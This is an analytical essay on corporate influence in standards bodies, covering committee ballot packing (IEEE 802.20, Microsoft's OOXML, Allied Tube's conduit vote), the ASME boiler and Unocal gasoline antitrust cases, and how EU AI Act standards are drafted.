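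Other bodies' choices help decide between these explanations. LDPC codes were already in standards for Wi-Fi and satellite television, whose committees had different members and different patents at stake. That is fairly good evidence that 3GPP's choice for data was sound. Polar codes had no such precedent. 5G was the first major standard to use them, and an older type of code had been adequate for 4G's control messages. If bargaining affected any part of the decision, it was more likely the choice of polar codes. But they were a defensible option, and engineers with no stake in the outcome might have chosen them too.

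### Whether committees choose well

Rysman and Simcoe studied the question across many standards in 2008, using patents that their owners had disclosed to standards bodies. Other patents already cited these more than usual before disclosure, which Gupta takes to mean that bodies such as 3GPP are good at picking important technology. Rosa (2023), in *Cooperation and Competition*, points to their finding that the returns on a patent rise after a standard includes it. The value of a patent in a standard therefore comes partly from the importance of the technology and partly from its inclusion in the standard.

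The finding makes it unlikely that committees routinely adopt poor methods. It doesn't show that they choose the best ones, because the comparison is with other patents in general rather than with the methods a committee rejected. A committee that chose the second-best of five excellent proposals because that proposal's sponsor had more friends would still do well on this measure.

A 1990 study by Weiss and Sirbu of how committees chose between competing technologies points the other way. According to Leiponen's summary, a proposal did better when its sponsors were large, submitted more written contributions, and had more power as buyers. Technical superiority had no significant effect, but it is harder to measure than a company's size, so the study may have missed some of its influence.

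Rosa's work helps explain how self-interested firms can produce good standards. In records of 3G and 4G development, Rosa found that specifications progressed faster when more contributions came from firms with similar expertise. In the fifth of groups whose firms were most similar, 10% more contributions shortened development by 1.4%, while the least similar fifth showed no detectable effect. Similar firms also competed harder to get their own patents into the standards. A firm claimed 1.3% fewer essential patents when the expertise of the other firms in its group was 1% closer to its own.

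Rosa then used an economic model to estimate what would have happened if every owner had been required to license its patents for free. Firms would have made 18% fewer contributions, and the first version of 4G, which took about three years, would have taken almost a year longer, but phones would have been $11 to $20 cheaper. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions about what motivates firms, but the trade-off is believable, because firms send good engineers partly in the hope of steering a standard towards their patents.

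It is hard in practice to tell useful effort from harmful effort. One way is to ask whether the same tactic would have worked for a worse proposal. Test results that rivals can repeat help a method only if it performs well, while a place at the top of the agenda, a promise of votes or the stamina to outlast an opponent will help any method. Sending thirty engineers can be useful or harmful, and so can working through an outside club, where firms may test a design or just count their supporters. Most of this research relies on counts of papers, posts and memberships, which can't separate useful effort from harmful effort.

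### Influence by country

Some governments worry more about China's influence over standards than about companies' influence. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), China held 21 leadership posts (secretariats and convenorships) at ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, the third-largest number of any country. At IEC it held only 15 secretariats in 2024, compared with 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84% of the ISO posts in 2023.

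To judge whether China had more than its share of posts, the Centre's researchers compared each country's posts with its output of patents and scientific articles. European countries, above all Germany, held more posts than their output would predict, and China held fewer. They concluded that any capture of ISO or IEC was not yet apparent, though it might become so. A 2022 survey of American industry for the US government had similar findings.

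Both made an exception for ITU-T, the ITU's telecommunications arm, where Chinese companies' share of annual contributions rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021. Participants there complained that committees were receiving dozens of poor proposals and lacked the procedures to deal with them.

Patents and articles are only a rough guide to how many posts a country deserves, especially since the Chinese state has subsidised both research and participation in standards work. A country may also hold a post without using it to influence standards, and ISO and IEC don't publish the voting records and proposal counts that would show who gets their way. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that China already controls these bodies, but it probably wouldn't reveal influence over a few standards that mattered a great deal to one government or company.

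In *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, Baron and Kanevskaia found that Chinese participants as a group held a smaller share of chairs than of seats at 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group. But Huawei was the first company to have more people at each of the three than any other organisation and, like other large firms, it held more than its proportional share of chairs. It had also hired far more people with experience of standards meetings than any competitor, and such experience is the best predictor of who becomes a chair.

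ISO and IEC statistics don't record employers. An American company with engineers in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could place its staff on five national delegations, and the figures would show experts from five countries.

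## How ballots have been packed

A firm that expects to lose a committee vote can try to change who votes, as the steel-conduit industry did with an American fire-safety code in the Allied Tube case. The method depends on whether individuals or countries vote, and a short review makes changing the voters easier.

### Where the votes come from

In many IEEE groups, a person earns a vote by attending meetings, so a firm can gain votes by sending more engineers or by paying consultants who sign in under the names of their own small companies. Suppose the smoke-alarm committee worked this way, with a 75% threshold and 20 independent members. A firm would need 60 friendly voters to pass a test that all 20 oppose. It would need only seven to block a rival's test that all 20 support, because 20 votes out of 27 is 74%.

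In ISO and IEC, a company has to win a country's vote inside its national committee. Some committees have fewer than ten members and let in any company that pays the fee. Every country's vote counts the same, so a company can gain one most easily through a small committee. A country can also upgrade from observer to participating member, and its vote then counts towards the two-thirds test as well as the total of all votes.

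Under fast-track procedures, certain outside organisations may submit a finished standard to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, which sends it straight to a national ballot. That skips the working group, the committee draft and the vote on whether to start the work. The procedure makes sense for a specification that the industry already uses and has reviewed properly. But it also lets a firm draft the standard in a friendlier organisation, and national committees then have a few months to check a text they didn't write.

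### The 802.20 group

IEEE's 802.20 group was writing a standard for mobile broadband in vehicles moving at up to 250 km an hour. Qualcomm supported it. Intel and Motorola supported mobile WiMAX, a competing technology from another IEEE group, so they stood to gain if 802.20 failed or was delayed.

The dispute began with the group's chair, Jerry Upton, who ran a consultancy. On the last day of a meeting in September 2005, Upton presented a late version of the rules for choosing a technology. Under a new clause, the group would start eliminating proposals at the first session that considered them. Members approved the rules 25 to 1, which left firms about five weeks to submit a complete proposal. In November the group voted 49 to 18 against allowing more time.

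Two Motorola employees and a consultant appealed. IEEE's appeal panel (2006) found that the chair had apparently not "fully and fairly" disclosed the change, so members had voted on misleading information. But it rejected two of the three objections and noted that the appellants had done too little work on a proposal of their own. Another IEEE panel (2006) later rejected a complaint by two Intel engineers about the chair's decision to open a ballot on the first draft.

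By January 2006 only a joint proposal from Qualcomm and Kyocera was left for the IEEE 802.20 standard. Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale* (2006) reports that an Intel engineer alleged that 20 or more consultants appeared to be voting improperly as a bloc. Qualcomm accused Intel and Motorola of stalling a rival to mobile WiMAX, according to the same magazine's *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard*. Motorola said it had appealed to make sure the group followed IEEE's procedures.

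In May 2006 the IEEE Standards Association told the 802.20 group that disclosures of members' true affiliations had been "materially incomplete" and that the group had become dominated. *Update on IEEE 802.20* (Mills, 2006), a later memo by the association's board chair, quotes the warning. On 8 June the board suspended all the group's work until October. *Status of 802.20* (Mills, 2006) explains that the group had become unusually contentious, with three appeals pending, and that a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency and possible dominance.

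### Who was paying the consultants

IEEE's voter lists gave a company name for each person, and consultants were usually listed under their consultancy. The November 2004 list contains 148 voters, 12 of them under Qualcomm's name. Upton is one of the 12, although an earlier list gives only the consultancy. But the trade press reported the Qualcomm connection as a new disclosure in June 2006.

In October 2006 IEEE told every member to declare anyone who had directly or indirectly paid for or requested their participation, even if a contract required them to keep it confidential. If a member made a false declaration, other people with the same affiliation could also lose their privileges. In IEEE's *802.20 Declarations of Affiliation*, ten people who were self-employed or worked for other firms declared an affiliation with Qualcomm. Seven of them had appeared on the 2004 list only under the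 names of consultancies.

The declarations don't show when Qualcomm began paying those seven. Even if it was already paying them in 2004, they and the 12 visible Qualcomm voters made up only 13% of the list. Low attendance made such a group more powerful than that share suggests. Only 26 people voted on the selection rules, and 67 on the extension. Technical decisions needed 75% approval, so 17 people could block one in a vote of 67.

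Qualcomm's opponents also had voters with undisclosed backers. The consultant who had joined Motorola's employees in the appeal was on the 2004 list under a consultancy's name and now declared Motorola as a backer. Another consultant declared Huawei.

Upton (2006) accused Motorola and other WiMAX companies of holding planning meetings and changing the mix of voters over five months so that they could dominate the group. Upton expected that the selection rules, which had passed 25 to 1, would now get less than half the votes. If so, the new voters had reversed the group's position on an unchanged document.

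In September 2006 the IEEE-SA board replaced all the officers of the 802.20 group and dissolved its balloting groups, as Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward* reported. The board also told the group's supervisors to look for efforts to block a standard as well as efforts to force one through.

Concerns about dominance continued, and on 16 July 2007 the supervisors ordered one vote per organisation. People still earned membership individually, but everyone affiliated with the same organisation now together named one voter and one alternate. In the 2006 declarations, Qualcomm had 33 people in the group and Samsung had 25, so each would have gone from dozens of potential votes to one. The group then voted, with no votes against, to send its draft to a ballot, according to Microwave Journal's *IEEE modifies balloting procedures in IEEE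 802.20*.

IEEE approved the standard in June 2008, and the supervisors then voted 9 to 0 to return to individual voting. During the debate, an official who had stepped aside because of a conflict of interest pointed out in a 2008 IEEE e-mail thread that nobody could tell whether the dominance had ended, because voting by unit had left no record of how individuals would have voted.

### A 6,000-page draft

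Office Open XML (OOXML) is the file format behind Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. The European Union had asked Microsoft to standardise its formats. A rival format, OpenDocument, was already an ISO standard and was backed by IBM and Sun Microsystems.

In late 2005 Microsoft gave 2,000 pages of documentation to Ecma International, an industry association. Two Microsoft employees chaired the Ecma committee, which had little room to change the design because its task was to write a standard "fully compatible" with Microsoft's formats. Ecma adopted the standard in December 2006, with IBM the only member voting against, and submitted it to JTC 1's fast track. By then it was about 6,000 pages long.

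National bodies had five months to vote on OOXML, which meant reading about 40 pages a day. Opponents calculated that OpenDocument's 867 pages had received 871 days of review, and that OOXML would need 18 years at that pace. The comparison is crude because reviewers can divide up a document, but few national committees had enough experts to check OOXML thoroughly.

### The Swedish vote

Sweden's national body, SIS, had nine members eligible to vote on OOXML two weeks before its vote, and 34 by the time of the vote. McNevin (2007), in *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote*, reported that 23 new companies had joined, all Microsoft certified partners. The committee approved OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with three abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). The original nine members all voted against or abstained, so every vote in favour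 came from a new member.

A Microsoft employee e-mailed two partners asking them to take part, and mentioned marketing activities and extra support. Microsoft replied in *Open XML* that the employee had withdrawn the message within hours, that Microsoft's Swedish managers had reported it to SIS, and that the e-mail hadn't affected the vote. The e-mail itself probably didn't change the outcome, since the result would still have been at least 23 to 6 without those two partners. But the reply doesn't explain why so many other Microsoft partners joined in the same fortnight.

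SIS, the Swedish standards body, annulled its vote on OOXML and said it would abstain because there was no time for another meeting. According to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007), its only stated reason for annulling the vote was that a participant had voted more than once. The companies that joined days before the ballot and voted together hadn't broken any rule. SIS later began requiring members to take part in the work before they could vote.

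### The first ballot and the second

An unusual number of countries also upgraded to participating member before the ballot closed on 2 September 2007, when JTC 1 had 41 participating members. A controversial draft can attract genuine interest, so an upgrade doesn't prove packing. But eight of the 17 participating members that voted yes submitted no comments on the 6,000-page text. If those eight had voted as observers, support among participating members would have been 9 out of 24 (38%) instead of 53%.

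The draft failed both tests. The table gives the results of that ballot and the votes after a 30-day reconsideration period in March 2008. ISO (2008) published only percentages for the later votes.

| Test | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% (17 of 32) | 75% |
| All votes against | At most 25% | 26% (18 of 69) | 14% |

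The 2007 ballot failed the second test by a single vote. If one country had changed from no to yes, the negative share would have been 24.6%. The ballot failed the first test by much more. Passing it would have taken five participating members changing from no to yes, seven changing from no to abstention, or 13 more voting yes with no additional votes against. The ballot would still have failed both tests if Sweden had voted yes.

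National bodies sent in 3,500 comments, or just over 1,000 once ISO removed duplicates. Ecma's replies filled 1,600 pages, and countries had six weeks to read them. Delegates then met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to consider 873 proposed changes. They discussed about a fifth of them and decided the rest by filling in a voting form, as the meeting had agreed. An editor was still merging the changes into the 6,000-page text during the 30 days when countries could reconsider their votes.

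Members reversed the result in those 30 days. If 32 participating members voted again, the 75% approval was a vote of 24 to 8, and three changes from yes to no would have defeated the draft. Norway's change was the most disputed. Its committee had grown from six or seven members to 30, and all the original members opposed OOXML. The standards body's managers changed the country's vote to yes although most of the committee wanted to keep the no. If Norway had kept its no, the draft would still have passed by 23 to 9, or 72%.

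ISO attributed the switched votes to the revisions, and some countries probably did get the changes they wanted. The national bodies of South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed. The heads of ISO and IEC advised their management boards to stop processing the appeals, saying that the procedure had followed the rules and that countries were responsible for their own votes. The boards let the standard go ahead in August 2008. A British court had already rejected a challenge to BSI's decision to vote yes.

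Germany's DIN, which had voted yes both times, found no serious breach of the rules but concluded that the fast-track procedure needed amending. JTC 1's working group on procedures instead recommended concepts for future resolution meetings that closely matched what had happened in Geneva. The lawyer Andrew Updegrove, whose firm represents the organisation that developed OpenDocument, complained that this amounted to approving the way the Geneva meeting was run.

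### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft argued that its opponents were campaigning just as hard. In February 2007 it accused IBM of leading a global effort to get national bodies to refuse even to consider OOXML, on the grounds that OpenDocument had been through JTC 1 first. Its standards director, Jason Matusow, also pointed to IBM's lobbying in Sweden, according to Neowin's *Swedes invalidate OOXML vote over fraud allegations*. EDRi's *OOXML* reported that opponents ran a website aimed at ISO's members and gathered more than 45,000 petition signatures.

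The comparison is fair for lobbying, since both sides had money at stake and tried to influence national bodies. But a committee can ignore a petition, not 23 new members who outvote it. Opponents tried joining too. Deutsche Telekom, which opposed OOXML, reportedly couldn't vote in Germany because it had applied too late. A deadline for newcomers can therefore keep out both a sponsor's recruits and a firm that has only just heard of a draft.

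It is harder to say whether Microsoft steered the standard. Informed, disinterested members might well have wanted a public description of a format that so many existing documents depended on, and the British Library and the US Library of Congress supported the standard. But such members would probably have insisted on more than five days to settle about 1,000 issues.

### What a vote threshold assumes

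A 75% threshold shows broad agreement only if the voters decide independently. Suppose 60 people vote on the smoke test and it passes by 45 votes to 15, with 20 of the yes votes coming from people paid by one alarm maker. Without those 20, support is 25 out of 40, or 63%, and the test fails. A chair who doesn't know who pays the 20 can't tell this result from broad agreement.

Grouping voters by employer would have exposed the consultants in 802.20, but it wouldn't have changed the result in Sweden. The newcomers there were separate companies with one vote each, linked to Microsoft by business partnerships. Partners may also support a standard without being asked, because it is good for their own business. A rule that discounted every voter with a commercial link to a sponsor would exclude many of the people who know the technology.

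The people responsible for fixing 802.20 had the same problem. IEEE asked the members of its 802 executive committee who had no conflict of interest to supervise the group. When the committee met by telephone in October 2006, only two participants had no apparent conflict, according to IEEE's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest*. Those two reviewed the others' disclosures and cleared nine more. Seven stood aside, including the chair of the panel that had ruled against Upton.

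## How firms have steered safety codes

A firm that wants a safety code to shut out a competitor can argue that the competitor's product is dangerous, and sometimes that is true. Packing the committee's vote is one way to win the argument, but firms have found others. Court or FTC proceedings put on record the details of three American disputes, over electrical wiring, boilers and gasoline.

### Why a firm might want a stricter rule

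Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a firm can profit by making its competitors' products more expensive to produce. This is less risky than predatory pricing, which had worried competition lawyers more. A predatory pricer sells at a loss until its rivals close and then tries to recover the money, whereas a firm that raises its rivals' costs can increase its price or market share straight away and gains even if the rivals survive. Salop and Scheffman's examples included a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals and cost the firm that promotes it almost nothing.

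Hviid and Olczak describe their model in *Raising rivals fixed costs* as the first formal model of the idea. Oliver Williamson had described an example in 1968, in which an industry-wide wage agreement cost small, labour-intensive firms more than it cost large, mechanised ones.

In the model, a dominant firm sets the price, and many small rivals produce as much as they profitably can at that price. In the earlier example, certification costs the leading alarm maker 10 cents an alarm and small makers $2. Suppose total sales fall 1% for every 1% rise in price, and small makers cut output 2% for every 1% fall in what they keep per alarm after paying for certification. The leader then raises its price by $1.

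| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an alarm | $20 | $21 |
| What small makers keep after certification | $20 | $19 |
| Small makers' sales | 5 million | 4.5 million |
| Leader's sales | 5 million | 5 million |
| All sales | 10 million | 9.5 million |

The leader sells as many alarms as before and earns 90 cents more on each, or $4.5 million a year. It would gain from any version of the rule that cost it less than $1 an alarm. In general, if the leader keeps its sales constant, the price rises by the small makers' extra cost divided by 1 + e/(s × r). Here e is the percentage fall in total sales when the price rises by 1%, s is the percentage change in the small makers' output when the price changes by 1%, and r is their share of the market. With e = 1, s = 2 and r = 0.5, the price rises by half of the small makers' $2 extra cost, or $1. If customers are quicker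 to stop buying when the price rises, e is larger and the leader gains less.

Customers lose if the extra dollar gets them only a certificate. But they can gain too if certification makes alarms better and they value the improvement at more than $1.

Asking for a stricter rule can also hurt the firm that asks. Puller (2006) modelled firms that use innovation to influence regulators. When a firm shows it can meet a tougher limit, the regulator may tighten the limit for that firm too, an effect Puller calls the ratchet. Whether the firm wants to influence the rule depends on how much the tighter limit would hurt it compared with its rivals.

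### Plastic conduit and the 1980 vote

Electrical conduit is the hollow tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all the conduit sold in the United States was steel. That year the manufacturer Indian Head began selling PVC plastic conduit, which it claimed was more flexible, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits.

Its sales depended heavily on the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body with more than 31,500 members, revises the code every three years. By the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court, 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the code word for word, and 19 more had adopted it with minor changes. Many insurers and inspectors also rejected products that the code left out.

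According to the Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), an expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) approved Indian Head's proposal to add PVC conduit to the 1981 National Electrical Code. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and its own sales agents, and they agreed to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no.

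The steel companies recruited 230 people. Allied brought in 155 of them, including staff from two divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a national sales director. The companies paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' memberships, registration and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders told the recruits where to sit and when to vote, and communicated by walkie-talkie and hand signals. Few recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke to explain their opposition.

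The members rejected PVC conduit by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, the other members had favoured it by 390 to 164, or 70%. The proposal would have passed if five recruits had not voted. The operation cost the steel companies roughly $435 per recruit. An FTC staff report cites the term "cheap exclusion" for conduct that costs little compared with the potential gain and is unlikely to improve efficiency.

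Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board, which decided that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them. Indian Head then sued under the Sherman Act. Allied conceded that it had conspired to keep PVC conduit out of the code and that it had a financial interest in doing so. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The trial judge overturned the verdict, an appeals court restored it, and in June 1988 the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by seven votes to two.

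In 1980 there were scientific grounds for concern that PVC conduit might burn in high-rise fires and give off toxic fumes. NFPA approved it for buildings of less than three storeys in the 1984 code and for all buildings in the 1987 code. The 1984 decision suggests that members without a stake might have approved it for low buildings in 1980, since a worry about high-rises was a poor reason to keep it out of a two-storey house. NFPA may also have learned more about the fumes between 1980 and 1984. But given the expert panel's approval and the 70% support among other members, it is likely that the recruits prevented the outcome that informed members wanted.

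### An official answer about boilers

A firm can also steer a code through an employee who helps to interpret it, without needing 230 voters. A heating boiler can explode if its water runs low while the burner is still firing, so the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge. By the early 1980s, 46 states had adopted the code.

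McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades with a float that sank as the water fell. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel introduced a fixed probe. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so its surface can dip below a probe for a moment even when there is plenty of water. Hydrolevel therefore added a short time delay to avoid needless shutdowns.

In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer, decided to switch to Hydrolevel. John James, an M&M vice president, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for this part of the code. James and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin (Blackmun, 1982, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp*). Hardin worked for an insurance company controlled by the conglomerate ITT, which bought M&M within the year.

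James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M vice president sent it. ASME's staff forwarded it, as they usually did, to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who wrote the reply. Because he treated the reply as "unofficial", he did not have to consult the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking its accuracy, and it went out on ASME stationery on 29 April 1971.

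Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The appeals court found a gap in this reasoning, because if the installer mounts the probe high enough, the delay ends and the fuel stops before the water reaches the danger point. M&M instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed to meet the code.

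Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction. By the time the subcommittee discussed the complaint in May 1972, James had become its chairman. ASME then wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning about them that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. ASME investigated in 1974, after an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, and cleared all its officials without discovering that James had been involved in the original letter. James's part came out in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1975, and Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, it sold all its assets for salvage value, except the lawsuit.

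The letter may not have been a one-off. In 1973 an M&M executive credited James with persuading code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of M&M's products, and called this "a planned strategy" that had helped the company win more than 70% of the market. The executive was recommending that M&M keep James, and so had a reason to exaggerate James's influence, but the recommendation also shows that M&M valued that influence.

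M&M settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and the court ordered it to pay $7.5 million. The appeals court upheld the finding of liability but found the damages excessive and sent them back for recalculation.

In May 1982 the Supreme Court also ruled against ASME, by six votes to three, although ASME had gained nothing from the scheme. Blackmun's majority opinion held that a standards body is liable when its officers break antitrust law while appearing to act on its behalf. Customers had believed Hardin's letter because it came from ASME, and only ASME could supervise all its officers. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to supervise them.

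Justice Lewis Powell objected that damages on this scale could destroy a nonprofit organisation, and that ASME, which was receiving 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, might stop answering them. But ASME had already begun publishing its answers, which gave competitors a chance to challenge them, and it corrected a few.

### California's clean-gasoline rules

The third dispute concerned a government regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB). In 1988 California's legislature told CARB to reduce car emissions by cost-effective means. Unocal, an oil company with refineries in the state, had researched how the make-up of gasoline affects exhaust and applied for a patent based on that research in December 1990.

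In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Unocal of misleading the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, summarised the allegations in his 2004 opinion *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California*. In June 1991 CARB held a workshop on possible fuel limits, which didn't include one for T50, the temperature at which half of a fuel has evaporated. Nine days later, Unocal presented research to CARB's staff to convince them that T50 mattered. Unocal's pending patent claims covered T50, but its managers decided not to mention them.

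Unocal gave CARB its equations for predicting emissions on 1 July and asked it to keep them confidential because they might give Unocal a competitive advantage. On 27 August Unocal wrote that it now considered the data "non-proprietary" and available to anyone who asked. CARB used the equations, and in November it adopted limits on eight properties of gasoline, five of which appeared in Unocal's patent claims. The following March, Unocal amended its claims to match the regulations more closely, much as Rambus fitted its claims to memory chips. Unocal received the patent in February 1994 but didn't announce it until January 1995, by which time refiners had spent billions of dollars on new equipment.

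Much of the case depends on the August letter. Unocal could say that it had given away data but not the right to make the fuels. A patent lawyer might have noticed the difference, but an air-quality official who had just seen Unocal drop its request for confidentiality probably wouldn't have.

Six oil companies sued to invalidate the patent and lost. A jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon on gasoline the companies had sold between March and July 1996, and they paid Unocal $91 million in damages, costs and legal fees. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2005), the patents could cost refiners more than $500 million a year. Unocal's economist had testified that drivers would pay 90% of any royalty. Until Unocal sold its California refineries in 1997, royalties could both bring it income and raise its competitors' costs.

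An FTC administrative judge dismissed the complaint in November 2003, mainly on the ground that the law protects attempts to influence government. The commissioners voted 5–0 to reinstate it in July 2004. The trial ended in January 2005. Chevron then agreed to buy Unocal for about $18 billion, and the companies settled in June, before the judge ruled. According to the FTC, they agreed to stop enforcing the patents, give them up to the public and drop the pending lawsuits. Unocal did not admit breaking the law.

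The FTC later estimated that the settlement had saved California drivers about $500 million a year. That is probably too high, since it works out to nearly six cents a gallon, while Unocal was offering licences at 1.2 to 3.4 cents to refiners that hadn't gone to court.

It also isn't clear that Unocal steered the rule itself. The FTC alleged that if Unocal had been honest, CARB would have avoided its patent claims, or Unocal would have had to accept different terms, or both. Three years later, the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar either-or argument in the Rambus case. If T50 mattered for clean air, a fully informed regulator might have written the same limit and negotiated a lower royalty.

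### When the safety concern is sincere

The jury found that Allied had acted, at least in part, on a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found Allied liable, because the company had "subverted" NFPA's consensus process and could have opposed PVC in ways that restricted competition less. The Supreme Court didn't decide how dangerous the plastic was. It noted that Allied was free to present accurate scientific evidence to a nonpartisan committee, which none of the 230 recruits had tried to do.

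In the boiler case, Blackmun noted that no one was challenging a good-faith interpretation that health or safety considerations reasonably supported. The opinion therefore left open how the law would treat a chair who honestly thought time delays were dangerous and whose employer benefited from that view. In the gasoline case, Unocal's sincerity about clean air didn't matter, because the FTC objected to what the company had told CARB about the company's rights.

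In these cases the judges and commissioners paid more attention to what firms did than to what they believed. This makes sense because belief and self-interest are hard to separate. A steel company's engineers probably hear more about the dangers of plastic than anyone else does, and have every reason to take those dangers seriously. A firm that cares nothing about safety is probably not liable if it presents accurate test results, but a firm that packs a meeting to keep out a truly dangerous product could be. A verdict against a firm therefore doesn't show that the code became less safe.

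### When lobbying loses its legal protection

American companies can generally lobby for laws that hurt their competitors without breaking antitrust law. The principle comes from a 1961 Supreme Court case about 24 railroads that campaigned against the trucking industry. According to MTSU's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc*, the railroads disguised some of their propaganda as spontaneous opinion, and Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Court still protected the campaign, reasoning that the Sherman Act regulates business rather than politics, and it didn't want to restrict the constitutional right to petition the government.

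In 1972, the Supreme Court confirmed in *California Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* that the protection also covers petitions to agencies and courts. It does not cover a "sham", such as a series of baseless legal challenges meant to burden a competitor, whether or not any succeeds.

Allied argued that lobbying NFPA deserved the same protection, because states adopted its code almost automatically and lacked the expertise to question it. The judges accepted that Allied had genuinely wanted to influence legislation. But no government had given NFPA official authority, and some of its members stood to profit from restraining trade. Allied had also brought in enough of its own people to make the decision, rather than only trying to persuade those who made it.

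A firm therefore loses the protection, at least when it has a financial interest and exercises decision-making power over a product standard in a private association that includes market participants. Obeying the association's rules doesn't restore it. Even then, the other side still has to prove that the firm unreasonably restrained trade.

The damages a successful plaintiff can recover are also limited. Indian Head's award covered sales it lost because customers and inspectors treated the code as authoritative, even where the law allowed plastic conduit. It did not cover sales lost because governments had written the code into law, and Allied said this legal adoption caused most of the harm. If firms remain immune from liability for that harm, a firm that steers a code may owe less in damages as more governments adopt it.

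Justice Byron White, who dissented, argued that the majority's description fitted practically every standards body, because the people who understand a product are mostly those who make or sell it. He feared that firms would stop warning committees about dangerous products if a jury could later decide whether the warnings were sincere. The majority answered that its ruling applied to firms that exercise decision-making authority, not to those that only try to persuade. This only partly answers White, since a company that argues honestly against a rival's product and then casts its own single vote has both tried to persuade and exercised that authority. Calkins (1988), in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment*, thought the decision had created new uncertainties but offered some hope of resolving older ones.

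A firm can also lose its protection by deliberately lying to a government agency, at least in the FTC's view. In the Unocal case, the commissioners limited this to lies that were told outside the political arena, concerned facts that someone can check, and were central to the agency's decision. It must also be possible to prove and undo the lies' effect without damaging the agency's integrity. They thought CARB's proceedings could qualify because the legislature had limited CARB's discretion and CARB had to rely on facts supplied by companies. The administrative judge had seen CARB's rulemaking as closer to legislation, and had noted that CARB had sources of information other than Unocal. Unocal settled, so no appeals court decided who was right.

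## How AI safety requirements get into standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general duties, and the European Commission then asks private standards bodies to write the technical detail. The National Electrical Code developed in the opposite order, with a private association writing the text before American states gave it legal force. The detail for the AI Act mostly concerns "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. Examples in the Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.

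### From a duty to a clause

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applications. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the software to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An inspector can't measure that directly, so someone has to decide which mistakes count, what data the firm must test on, and how many mistakes are acceptable.

The Commission starts by sending the standards bodies a formal request that lists the subjects it wants covered. It sent the first one for AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it replaced this with a request based on the final Act and moved the deadline to August 2025. The committee missed both deadlines, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note on the law's timetable. A firm that wants a subject included or left out can lobby the Commission at this stage, as it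 would over any other official decision.

The requests went to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021. Much of the argument among its experts is about verbs, because a firm can fail an audit only on a requirement, which a standard marks with "shall". "Should" marks a recommendation and "can" a possibility.

Under the October 2025 draft of CEN-CENELEC's quality-management standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), a provider (the EU AI Act's term for a firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name) "shall" review its quality system at planned intervals and "should" continually improve it. It "can" set up a channel through which staff report concerns. The draft describes a good channel in detail, including protection from reprisals, but a firm without any channel would still comply. The committee had a legal reason for making the channel optional,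 since the Act's article on quality management doesn't list one. Still, a firm that can't keep a subject out of a draft may get most of what it wants by having "shall" changed to "can".

The draft then goes through an enquiry and normally a final vote, much as at ISO, and anyone can comment through a national body during the enquiry. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to allow publication straight after a successful enquiry, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. This gives opponents one less chance to stall a standard, but it also means that countries may not vote on changes the drafters make after the enquiry.

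The European Commission described its role in a reply to an inquiry opened in 2025 by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven officials observe JTC 21 and explain the law, but they don't draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft against a checklist that calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. According to the Commission, the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

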